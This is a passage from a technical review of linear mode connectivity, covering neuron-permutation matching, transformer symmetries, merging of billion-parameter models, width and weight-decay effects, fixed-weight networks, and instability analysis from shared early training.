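All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST. After weight matching, the midpoint network had a lower test loss than either original. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the barrier shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero at 32 times the standard width, with LayerNorm in place of BatchNorm. This was the first time a straight line between independently trained ResNets had no barrier. On ImageNet, matching two ResNet-50s of standard width reduced the barrier by 67%. In that experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues recomputed the BatchNorm statistics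 after averaging, which partly corrects variance collapse. They did this both with and without matching, so it does not explain the improvement.

In another experiment, they matched five MNIST networks and averaged them all. The averaged network had a lower test loss than any of the five originals (0.073, against 0.111 to 0.153), but its test accuracy of 98.3% was slightly lower than any of theirs. Averaging seems to make overconfident predictions more moderate, which can lower cross-entropy even when fewer predictions are correct.

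Matching failed at standard width for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. *Git Re-Basin* also lists failures for VGG networks on MNIST, for fully connected MNIST networks trained with a badly chosen learning rate, and for ConvNeXt, an image network whose design allows few neurons to be reordered. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) reports that a method that learns a softened version of the neuron order still left a small barrier between two-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Narrow networks may have no good order, or the searches may be missing it, which is why Ainsworth and colleagues considered the conjecture practically impossible to disprove at realistic widths. The failures are also consistent with the conjecture, which covers only networks above an unspecified width. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks can be connected without matching.

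Weight matching also found no low-barrier line between networks early in training, and the barriers fell gradually as training went on. Ainsworth and colleagues cite concurrent work by Benzing and colleagues, which found that an order identified at the end of training also connected the same two networks at their random starting points. A suitable order may therefore exist from the beginning and become detectable only once training has shaped the weights, so the falling barriers do not necessarily show that training creates the connectivity.

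### Two networks that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. The task is to decide whether a point (x₁, x₂) in the square from −1 to 1 has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, and both compute the same function,

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

which is 0 for points in the class and negative for points outside it. They do the work in a different sequence. The first layer of A computes ReLU(1 − x₁) and ReLU(−x₂), so it tests x₂ and passes x₁ along, since 1 − x₁ is never negative in the square. The first layer of B computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(1 + x₂), so it tests x₁ and passes x₂ along. Each network performs the other test in its second layer.

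B's first layer can be ordered in only two ways. In the given order, x₁ and x₂ cancel in the average, so both neurons compute ReLU(½) and the midpoint network gives the same answer for every input. With B's neurons swapped, the averaged neurons compute ReLU(1 + (x₂ − x₁)/2) and ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2), so the network's output depends only on x₂ − x₁. This difference is 0.8 for both (−0.4, 0.4) and (−0.9, −0.1), but only the first point belongs to the class, so the midpoint network must get one of them wrong. Reordering the second layer cannot help, because it receives the same input for both points.

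Because both networks are perfect, they disprove the claim that all good solutions connect after reordering. They don't contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD is likely to reach, because Ainsworth and colleagues wrote the weights by hand instead of training the networks. Any explanation of connectivity therefore has to include the training method. The failures with badly chosen learning rates on MNIST also support this.

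### Pairs of networks and larger groups

The conjecture is that the neurons of each network can be reordered once so that no barrier remains between any two networks. Most of the evidence is for a weaker claim, because the experiments choose a new order for every pair. If networks B and C are each reordered to connect to A, they are not guaranteed to connect to each other.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates these claims. Weak connectivity means that for each pair in a group of networks, some neuron order connects the two. Strong connectivity means that a single order of each network connects it to all the others at once. The paper argues that earlier evidence supported only the weak version. The searches by Entezari and colleagues are consistent with this, since they did much worse with five networks than with pairs. The paper also shows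 an intermediate result, in which a single order aligned two networks at every step of training and through successive rounds of pruning, where researchers delete the smallest weights and train again. With three networks, the barriers fell as the networks became wider, which is the first evidence that the strong version may hold for wide networks.

*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* examines a weaker alternative to the conjecture. In a star domain, a central point connects to every other point by a straight line inside the set, but two other points need not connect this way.

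*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) explains why weight matching works by splitting each weight matrix into directions and scaling factors. Any matrix picks out certain directions in its input, scales each by a factor (a singular value), and sends it to a certain direction in the output. Reordering neurons can turn the directions but cannot change the factors. Weight matching mainly lines up the directions with the largest factors, which determine most of what the network computes, and leaves the rest poorly aligned. It reduces the distance between two trained networks only slightly, so bringing the weights closer together doesn't explain why it works.

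In groups of networks, neuron orders found by weight matching carry over better from one pair to another than orders found with the straight-through estimator. The straight-through estimator fits the order to the loss along one line, and that order may not suit other lines.

### What theory can prove

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, treat the neurons in a wide layer as random draws from a distribution of possible neurons, so two training runs give two samples from the same distribution. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one collection of points onto another with the least total movement. For two collections of equal size, it reduces to the assignment problem above. As the samples grow, each neuron in one has a closer match in the other, and the barrier shrinks.

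Two sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with SGD, are provably linearly connected with high probability after the neurons of one are reordered. The bounds for deeper networks assume that the neurons in each layer have independent weights, which training does not ensure. The required width depends strongly on how many dimensions the neurons' weights occupy, since random points in many dimensions lie far apart. Networks whose neurons stay close to a few directions should therefore be much easier to match.

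*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As the student network becomes wider, the barrier that remains after matching falls, rises, and then falls again, so even in this simple setting a wider network can have a higher barrier than a narrower one.

### Transformers have more symmetries

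Reordering neurons lowers the barrier much less in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each word fragment, or token, by a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate, each using this list as input and adding its output back to it. An attention layer has several heads, and each head computes how much one token draws on another by comparing a "query" computed from the first with a "key" computed from the second.

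*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes to the weights that leave a transformer's function unchanged. Feed-forward neurons can be reordered, and so can attention heads. Within a head, the attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse transpose of M changes nothing. The whole residual stream can also be rotated. Normalisation divides each vector by its overall size, which a rotation preserves, so the layers that read the stream can absorb the rotation. This holds directly for RMSNorm, and for LayerNorm after the weights are rewritten. Two independently trained transformers may therefore differ by an arbitrary rotation, which reordering neurons and heads cannot undo.

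The method started from a weight-matching solution that included a rotation, then trained the rotation and the neuron orders to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the line between the two networks. The vision transformers and GPT-2-style language models had six layers each, and the language models were trained on a collection of books.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
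|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only reordering of the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

These are loss barriers on test data. Allowing rotations removed the barrier for the vision models, but the language models kept a barrier of 0.41. Training left the order of the heads and neurons essentially unchanged and only adjusted the rotation, mostly by less than 45 degrees, so weight matching had already found a good starting point. The method uses training data and gradient steps, but no step changes what either endpoint network computes. This makes it stronger evidence than a trained bend, which introduces a new network.

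How freely two transformers can be matched depends on how they represent the positions of tokens. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) analysed rotary position encoding, which most recent language models use. It inserts a rotation R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, between the query and key weights. Transforming the weights by M then gives W_Q M R M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, which equals the original product only if MR = RM. For a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves M with 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional weights, no other changes preserve the function of such an attention layer.

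Aligning the weights inside each attention head, as well as reordering the heads, removes much more of the loss barrier than reordering alone. Tran and colleagues took trained transformers, replaced the first attention layer with random weights, and retrained only that layer in several separate runs. Reordering the heads left 62% to 91% of the barrier between the runs, and also aligning the weights inside each head left 7% to 12%.

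When Tran and colleagues retrained the whole model from scratch, they found connectivity only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three large text collections, despite extensive trials with different head orders and random seeds. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for linear connectivity. But they also explain that their result is inconclusive, because no one has a complete description of the symmetries of a full transformer and no test can show that a matching is the best one available. Unlike Theus and colleagues' matching, theirs did not train on the loss of the averaged network, so it may have missed a good alignment.

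Mixture-of-experts models contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that decides which experts process each token. This design adds another symmetry, because reordering the experts leaves the function unchanged if the router's outputs are reordered to match. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the study of linear connectivity to these models.

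### Billion-parameter models

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested matching on published models that other groups had trained at full scale. The language models they tested include pairs from the Pythia family, with one model trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They trained transformations for both networks in each pair, including the matrices inside the attention heads, and kept the orders that weight matching had found.

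| Pair | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Theus and colleagues' method | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, large, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching alone, which worked well on wide ResNets, barely lowers the barrier here. Li and Shen's method reduced it from 3.74 to 0.18 for the largest Pythia pair, with 6.9 billion weights per model. It left a barrier of 1.53 for a pair of OLMo-7B models, which are similar in size, so size alone does not explain how well the method works. Matching models of this size took about a day on four graphics processors.

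Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks is equivalent to applying a single transformation to one of them, so the lower barriers come from an easier optimisation. The barriers in the last column are therefore upper limits, and a better optimiser might lower them further.

The low barriers for Pythia understate how much the loss rises along the line between the networks. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and also measured the loss on it. For the largest pair, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 13 at both ends and 15.7 at the midpoint, which gives the barrier of 0.18. But the perplexity is only 9.7 one tenth of the way along the line, and the loss at the midpoint is 0.48 higher than at that point. This is probably because training fitted the intermediate networks to WikiText, while the two endpoints could not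 adapt because the transformations leave their function unchanged.

Tests on other tasks support this reading. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the matched midpoint of the 1-billion-weight pair answered 64% correctly, against 84% for the original model and 36% for plain averaging. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, it scored 56% against the original's 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The merged model therefore kept a good part of the original's ability on SciQ but very little of its ability on PIQA. Li and Shen acknowledge the gap and suggest that matching with more data would narrow it.

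### A small gain in accuracy near the ends

The loss barrier is set by the worst network on the line. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked for the best one and found that accuracy rises slightly just after the line leaves either endpoint. They trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, split them into 50 pairs, applied weight matching, and chose the point on the line using only training images. At 16 times the standard width, moving one tenth of the way towards the matched partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.181 percentage points, or about 18 of the 10,000 test images. The gain was 0.118 points at 8 times the standard width and 0.053 at 4 times. It was negligible at standard and double width, where large barriers remain even after matching.

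The spread between individual networks was almost as large as the gain (a standard deviation of 0.137 points at 16 times the width), but the average gain over 100 networks is clearly above zero. The gain also depends on matching. Moving towards an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.073 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction made practically no difference. Moving towards the matched partner with the sign of about half of the weight changes reversed at random lowered accuracy by 0.077 points. The improvement is therefore specific to the weights of the other trained network, and a general smoothing effect of small changes does not explain it.

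A matched partner improved a network more when the network made more errors. When Kiss and colleagues deleted 95% of each network's weights, average accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the same small step then raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. The gain was also larger partway through training than at the end.

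## Networks that can be averaged without matching neurons

Unrelated neuron orders do not fully explain the barrier. In experiments, very wide networks average well even when their neurons are in unrelated orders, and some designs that remove permutation symmetry, so that neurons cannot exchange places, still have high barriers.

### Making the networks wider

Ito and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random initialisations and averaged them without reordering their neurons. They used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They varied the widths from one eighth to 16 times the standard, and up to 32 times for ResNet-20. The averaged network's test accuracy rose steadily with width and came close to that of the original networks.

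The midpoint's loss stayed too high even at widths where its accuracy had recovered. It predicted the right class but with little confidence, because its raw outputs (logits) were too small. Temperature scaling corrects this by multiplying all the logits by one number before they become probabilities, without changing which class scores highest. Ito and colleagues fitted this number on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%. For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, they also recomputed the BatchNorm statistics after averaging.

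The table gives the barriers at the midpoint for the widest networks, with accuracy in percentage points and loss after temperature scaling.

| Network and data | Accuracy barrier, no matching | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, no matching | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16× width, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected, 16× width, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
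| VGG-11, 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-20, 32× width, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Each figure is an average over only three pairs, and the accuracy barriers for the two convolutional networks have standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.7 points. That is too much variation to conclude that matching does harm, but matching clearly was not needed. By Frankle and colleagues' threshold of 2 percentage points, the MNIST and VGG-11 pairs are connected, and the other two are slightly above the threshold.

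Ito and colleagues also shuffled the neurons of both networks at random before averaging, and accuracy stayed high. This rules out a hidden shared neuron order as the explanation, such as one caused by reusing a random seed. The test otherwise adds little, since two independent runs already end with their neurons in unrelated orders.

### Most neurons in a very wide network are idle

In the second hidden layer of the widest MNIST network, 95% of the neurons had negligible pre-activations, meaning their mean square was less than 1% of the largest in the layer. The share of such neurons ranged from 91% to 99% across the layers of VGG-11 and from 62% to 99.8% across those of ResNet-20.

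The MNIST layer has 8,192 neurons, so each network uses about 400 of them. Two random sets of 400 share only about 20 neurons. If the layer had 512 neurons and each network still used 400, they would share about 310.

The earlier two-neuron example can be extended to four hidden neurons. Network A uses the first two, with input and output weights (1, −1, 0, 0), and network B uses the last two, with weights (0, 0, 1, −1). Both compute x. The midpoint network has weights (½, −½, ½, −½) in both layers, so it computes x/2. In the two-neuron example, both networks used the same neurons and the midpoint computed 0. The neurons are just as badly matched here, but because the two networks use different ones, doubling the midpoint's output recovers x.

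The cross terms from the earlier derivation, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations, are zero in this example. Ito and colleagues call this condition reciprocal orthogonality, meaning that W_A h_B = 0 and W_B h_A = 0 in every layer after the first. It holds approximately in wide networks because B's activations arrive at neurons that A hardly uses. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, probably helps. The output weights of a neuron that never fires get no gradient, so weight decay shrinks them.

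Separate sets of active neurons also prevent errors at the ReLU, because the ReLU of the average equals the average of the ReLUs when only one of the two networks has a nonzero pre-activation at each neuron. High dimension helps as well. Even for two long vectors of random Gaussian numbers, these two quantities have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, and the similarity was higher in the wide networks.

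### The signal halves at every layer

Under these two conditions, and without biases, the interpolated network's activations at layer ℓ are

h_ℓ = (1 − a)^ℓ h_ℓᴬ + a^ℓ h_ℓᴮ

Ito and colleagues call this layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. The proof is by induction over layers. If the formula holds at layer ℓ − 1, layer ℓ multiplies its input, (1 − a)^(ℓ−1) h_A + a^(ℓ−1) h_B, by the averaged weights, (1 − a)W_A + aW_B. The cross terms vanish, leaving (1 − a)^ℓ W_A h_A + a^ℓ W_B h_B, and ReLU then acts on the two parts separately.

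The midpoint network's activations are the average of the two networks' activations, multiplied by a factor that halves at every layer, from 1 at the first to 1/512 at the tenth. If both networks give the correct one of ten classes a logit of 8 and the other classes 0, averaging their logits gives the correct class a probability of 99.7% and a loss of 0.003. The midpoint network's logit for the correct class is only 8/512, or about 0.016, which gives a probability of 10.1% and a loss of 2.29, close to the 2.30 of random guessing. The midpoint network still classifies this example correctly, and multiplying its logits by 512 turns it into an exact logit ensemble.

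Away from the midpoint, the ensemble weights the two networks very unequally. At a = 1/4, their logits have weights (3/4)^10 and (1/4)^10, a ratio of about 59,000 to 1, so the interpolated network behaves almost exactly like A.

The measurements fit this account. As width increased, W_A h_B shrank relative to W_A h_A in every layer after the first, and the midpoint's logits became almost parallel to the average of the two networks' logits. The activations of the fully connected networks shrank exponentially with depth, as predicted, but those of VGG-11 and ResNet-20 did not, presumably because the recomputed BatchNorm statistics restored their scale.

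Reciprocal orthogonality differs from layerwise linear feature connectivity, which Zhou and colleagues found in pairs that had a short shared start or matched neurons. That property relies on commutativity, which requires the cross terms to sum to W_A h_A + W_B h_B. If the cross terms are zero, so is that sum, and the averaged layer outputs nothing. A working pair therefore cannot satisfy both conditions exactly. Commutativity favours similar weights, whereas reciprocal orthogonality requires nearly unrelated ones. After weight matching, most of the active neurons of the two wide networks did overlap, so matching replaces one mechanism with the other.

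Wide networks' general tolerance of weight changes does not fully explain why they can be averaged. Ito and colleagues moved a network in a random direction by the same distance that separated it from its partner. In wide networks this barely affected accuracy or loss, but it also left the hidden activations almost unchanged, because the same total change was spread over far more weights. The hidden activations of two independently trained networks are not this similar. General tolerance also would not predict the shrinking signal or the need to correct the temperature.

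### What brings the barrier back

All the results above come from networks trained with a weight decay of 0.003. When Ito and colleagues reduced it to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 even at the greatest widths. The cross terms no longer vanished, and ReLU no longer acted separately on the two signals. Their explanation is that strong weight decay keeps the weight matrices low-rank, so that each layer uses few neurons. (One sentence in the paper's appendix has smaller weight decay giving smaller barriers in wide networks. This contradicts the main experiment and is probably a slip.)

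The optimiser also affects the barrier. Networks trained with Sophia, which also uses estimates of the loss's curvature, had better accuracy and lower loss but clear barriers in every case except MNIST. Ito and colleagues did not retune the settings for Sophia, and the barriers still fell as width increased, so greater width or stronger weight decay might remove them.

Making ResNet-20 32 times wider gives it about a thousand times as many weights, to sort tiny photographs into only ten classes. The barrier also disappeared with width on CIFAR-100, but there are no results for larger image collections or for language models. At moderate widths, matching neurons still lowers the barrier considerably. Without temperature scaling, pairs of wide networks still have a loss barrier under either standard definition, even where their accuracy barrier is close to zero.

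### Stopping neurons from changing places

The opposite approach is to build networks in which each neuron has a fixed identity. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, tried two designs. In the first, they set a few randomly chosen input weights of every neuron to random values and never trained them. The layer's weight matrix is

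M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, W holds the trainable weights, F the fixed ones, and the mask M is 1 where a weight is trainable and 0 where it is fixed. Both networks of a pair have the same M and F, but start from different random values of W.

If each neuron in a layer has a different pattern of fixed weights, reordering the neurons moves those weights to the wrong places. Lim and colleagues proved that such a network has no permutation symmetry when the fixed weights are zero. Let M₁ be the mask that marks the fixed weights in the first hidden layer. A reordering P₁ of that layer would have to leave the mask unchanged, so P₁M₁ = M₁. Since the rows of M₁ all differ, P₁ must leave every neuron in place. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

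The second design changes the activation function. It multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from that neuron's own fixed random mixture of all the pre-activations in the layer. Swapping two neurons therefore changes the function the network computes.

The table gives the midpoint barriers in test loss, averaged over at least five pairs. The last row is for a graph neural network that classifies research papers by using the citations between them.

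| Network and data | Standard | Standard, matched neurons | Mixed gates | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8× width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, paper citations | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Fixed weights worked better than matching the neurons of standard networks, and required no alignment after training. The gates helped much less. The ResNet of standard width kept a substantial barrier even with fixed weights, and the barrier varied a lot between pairs of networks (standard deviation 0.72).

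Networks can be linearly connected without being close together in weight space. Pairs of graph networks with fixed weights were only about 9% closer than standard pairs, but their barrier was 0.07 instead of 1.45. In a large collection of small ResNets, the networks with fixed weights were further apart than the standard ones.

Fixing some of the weights made the networks slower to train and less accurate. Standard ResNets took 11 passes through the training data on average to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most strongly constrained ones took up to 72. Across the small ResNets that Lim and colleagues trained with many different settings, test accuracy averaged 64.0% with fixed weights and 73.8% without them.

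The fixed weights also had to be large. In one typical setting, their standard deviation was 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that weights of this size could change training in ways unrelated to symmetry, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing permutations. The need for large weights is also puzzling because their proof covers fixed weights of zero.

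### When neurons keep the same role

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain why the size of the fixed weights matters. They call neurons identifiable if independent training runs consistently give them the same roles. They define a neuron's realization cost for a function as the smallest size of trainable weights with which it can compute that function on the inputs that actually occur. Weight decay and gradient training favour small weights, so a role should go to the neuron that can perform it with the smallest weights. If two neurons can swap roles with little increase in weight size, different runs may assign the roles differently, even if the network has no exact symmetry.

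One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how this depends on the data. A layer has four inputs that carry only two signals, p and q, in the pattern (p, εp, q, εq). Neuron 1 receives only the first and last inputs, and neuron 2 only the middle two, because the other weights are masked to zero. If ε = 0.1, neuron 1 needs a weight of 1 to compute p but a weight of 10 to compute q, and the reverse holds for neuron 2. The squared weights add up to 2 if neuron 1 computes p and neuron 2 computes q, and to 200 if they swap, so every run should settle on the same assignment. With the same masks but ε = 1, the squared weights add up to 2 for both assignments, and the choice is left to chance.

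In real images, a neuron whose mask blocks one pixel can usually estimate it from neighbouring pixels, so masks alone seldom give neurons distinct roles.

Nonzero fixed weights add a second source of cost. Take the simplest case, in which every weight is trainable and neuron i also has a fixed vector v_i added to its weights. To end with total weights u_i, it needs a trainable part r_i = u_i − v_i. The extra cost of swapping the roles of neurons i and j is

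‖u_j − v_i‖² + ‖u_i − v_j‖² − ‖r_i‖² − ‖r_j‖² = 2‖v_i − v_j‖² + 2(r_i − r_j)·(v_i − v_j)

When the fixed vectors are zero, the swap introduces no error. When they are much larger than the trainable parts, the first term dominates and every swap introduces a large error. The distance between fixed vectors counts only directions in which the inputs vary, so large fixed weights can still fail to prevent swaps on data with little variety. For m neurons and inputs that vary in k dimensions, Bürgin and colleagues prove that the smallest distance between two fixed vectors is, with high probability, at least on the order of √k · m^(−2/k).

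They tested this prediction on artificial data with layers of 64 neurons and large fixed weights:

| Dimensions in which the data vary (k) | √k · 64^(−2/k) | Drop in accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

Each drop is an average over only two pairs, but the drops follow the predicted order. The estimated effects of swaps on the total size of the weights are consistent with this order. Many swaps required only a small increase with two dimensions, and none did with 32. When the fixed weights were zero, most swaps caused almost no increase or even a reduction.

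On MNIST, networks with distinct masks and fixed weights of zero have no permutation symmetry, but they still had a high barrier, as standard networks do. Bürgin and colleagues then matched the neurons as they would in ordinary networks, which lowered the barrier about as much as it does for standard networks. The neurons had taken different roles in different runs, just as they do without masks. With large fixed weights, the barrier disappeared for the fully connected networks and shrank for ResNets. The original neuron order then scored almost as well on activation matching as the best reordering, and much better than random reorderings.

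Another experiment changed only how the data were laid out. It copied each of two random signals into between one and ten of a network's 20 inputs and set the masked weights to zero. When each signal occupied a single input, the masks alone were enough to connect the networks. When each signal had ten copies, the midpoint barrier was high, because almost any neuron had an unmasked connection to at least one copy of a given signal.

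Large fixed weights also make averaging easier because they largely determine whether a neuron's pre-activation is positive or negative. The neuron is therefore active on mostly the same inputs in both networks and all along the line between them. ReLU then acts almost linearly, so the layer's output is close to the weighted average of the two original networks' outputs. However, Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer network cannot approximate certain functions well if its trainable parts stay small compared with its fixed weights. This may be one reason for the lower accuracy in Lim and colleagues' experiments.

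### Consequences for the permutation account

Unrelated neuron orders create an accuracy barrier when neurons at the same position have important but different functions in the two networks. At ordinary widths most positions are in use, so unrelated orders almost guarantee such conflicts. In very wide networks trained with strong weight decay, most positions are idle in at least one of the two networks, so conflicts are rare even when the neuron orders are unrelated.

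This makes earlier matching experiments, in which barriers fell as networks became wider, harder to interpret. Ito and colleagues note that researchers usually attributed the drop to the larger number of possible neuron orders, which makes a good one easier to find. Width may also have lowered the barriers directly, but how much is unclear because the effect of width alone depends heavily on weight decay.

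The experiments with fixed weights support the permutation account at ordinary widths, but they also show that it needs a looser definition of symmetry. In the masked networks with fixed weights of zero, no reordering of neurons preserves both the function and the pattern of fixed weights, yet these networks behave as if one did. The account requires only that training can give the same role to different neurons with a similar loss on the actual data. Exact symmetry guarantees this, but correlated inputs can allow nearly the same freedom without it.

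## When two runs from one starting point end up connected

Neuron matching and extra width are ways to avoid the barrier between networks that started from different random weights. Two networks can also avoid it by sharing the first part of their training. According to Yao and colleagues, researchers commonly find linear mode connectivity either after shared early training or after aligning the networks' weights. Copies of one network start with identical weights, so their neurons are in the same order, and any barrier between them comes from training after the copying.

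### Train, copy, and train on

Frankle and colleagues call their procedure instability analysis. It has four steps:

1. Train a randomly initialised network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end of the usual schedule, each with its own SGD noise.
4. Measure the error barrier on the straight line between the two finished networks.

If the two copies are connected under the 2-point threshold, the network is stable at step k, meaning that SGD noise after that step no longer affects which basin it ends in. When k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights, and when k is the last step, they are identical and so trivially connected. Varying k shows how early in training the connection appears.

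Sharing the random starting weights is not enough to connect most networks. With k = 0, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. It rose by less than one point only for LeNet, a small network with 266,000 weights trained on MNIST. Frankle and colleagues knew of one earlier example of two runs connected this way, by Nagarajan and Kolter, which also used small MNIST networks.

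The barrier fell as k increased, and every network became stable well before the end of training.

| Network | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | iteration 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | iteration 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

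*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) also reports that copies of a network reach different basins if they are made before a very early transition time, and the same basin if they are made after it.

Copies made later also have fewer steps in which to drift apart, which could by itself explain the falling barrier. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for the full number of steps, however late they were made, and restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones, so the barrier falls because of the state of the network when the copies are made.

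### What is settled early and what is not

When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 become stable, they are still closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones, and the copies go on to move far apart. When ResNet-20 was copied at iteration 2,000, the distance between the two finished copies was more than half the distance the network travels during all of training. The same was true of VGG-16, while the figure was about half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Like Lim and colleagues' networks with fixed weights, the copies are connected without being close together. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, copies that were connected at the end were also generally connected at every epoch during training.

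Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that two finished copies classify differently. The count hardly depended on when they had made the copies, so the copies' predictions are not settled early. The count also showed no relationship with the barrier.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found something similar without measuring barriers. They trained ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 identically for some number of epochs and then let the randomness differ, with 100 networks for each setting. Final accuracy varied nearly as much when the randomness began to differ after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it differed from the start, and the spread shrank only gradually after that. This is compatible with early stability, because two networks can lie in one basin and still make different mistakes.

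A 2022 study by Yunis and colleagues, reprinted in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), extends both points to groups of networks. They took the end points of several runs that shared their early training and found low loss throughout their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those networks. The end points all had high accuracy, but they shared only a small number of correct predictions.

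### Sparse subnetworks

Frankle and colleagues also used instability analysis to study the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could have trained to full accuracy alone. To find one, researchers train the large network, delete its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step, and train again. Resetting to the random starting weights worked for LeNet but not for the standard versions of the four larger networks. At the heaviest pruning levels tested, subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable to SGD noise. They became stable when reset to iteration 500 for ResNet-20, iteration 1,000 for VGG-16, epoch 5 for ResNet-50 and epoch 6 for Inception-v3, and they began to reach full accuracy at close to the same points. Subnetworks with randomly chosen weights deleted were unstable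 at every reset point, except in LeNet. This evidence is a correlation over a limited range of pruning (13% to 51% of weights remaining for ResNet-20). With lighter pruning, subnetworks no longer become stable and reach full accuracy at close to the same reset point.

### Which training choices matter

Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked for the factors that break connectivity between two runs from the same random weights. They started with a model with no hidden layers, whose loss is convex. Between any two sets of weights, a convex loss never rises above the straight line joining the losses at those two points, so there can be no barrier. They then added one complication at a time.

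The first was depth without ReLU. A stack of linear layers can compute only a linear function, but its loss is no longer convex in the weights, because the layers' weights multiply each other. The table gives test error barriers on MNIST, in percentage points, for batches of 1,024 images.

| Layers | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
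| 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

The optimiser Adam adapts the step size separately for each weight. Every network in the table computes a linear function of the image, so ReLU cannot have caused the barriers of 48 to 74 points. Networks trained with SGD had no such barriers at any depth.

Adding ReLU and depth together produced barriers even with SGD, but a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons stayed connected, with a barrier of 0.05 points. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained this network with Adam at the higher learning rate, the barrier rose to 2.86 points. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training, lowered it to 0.23. Warm-up changes only the first steps, so this is further evidence that those steps determine whether two runs end up connected.

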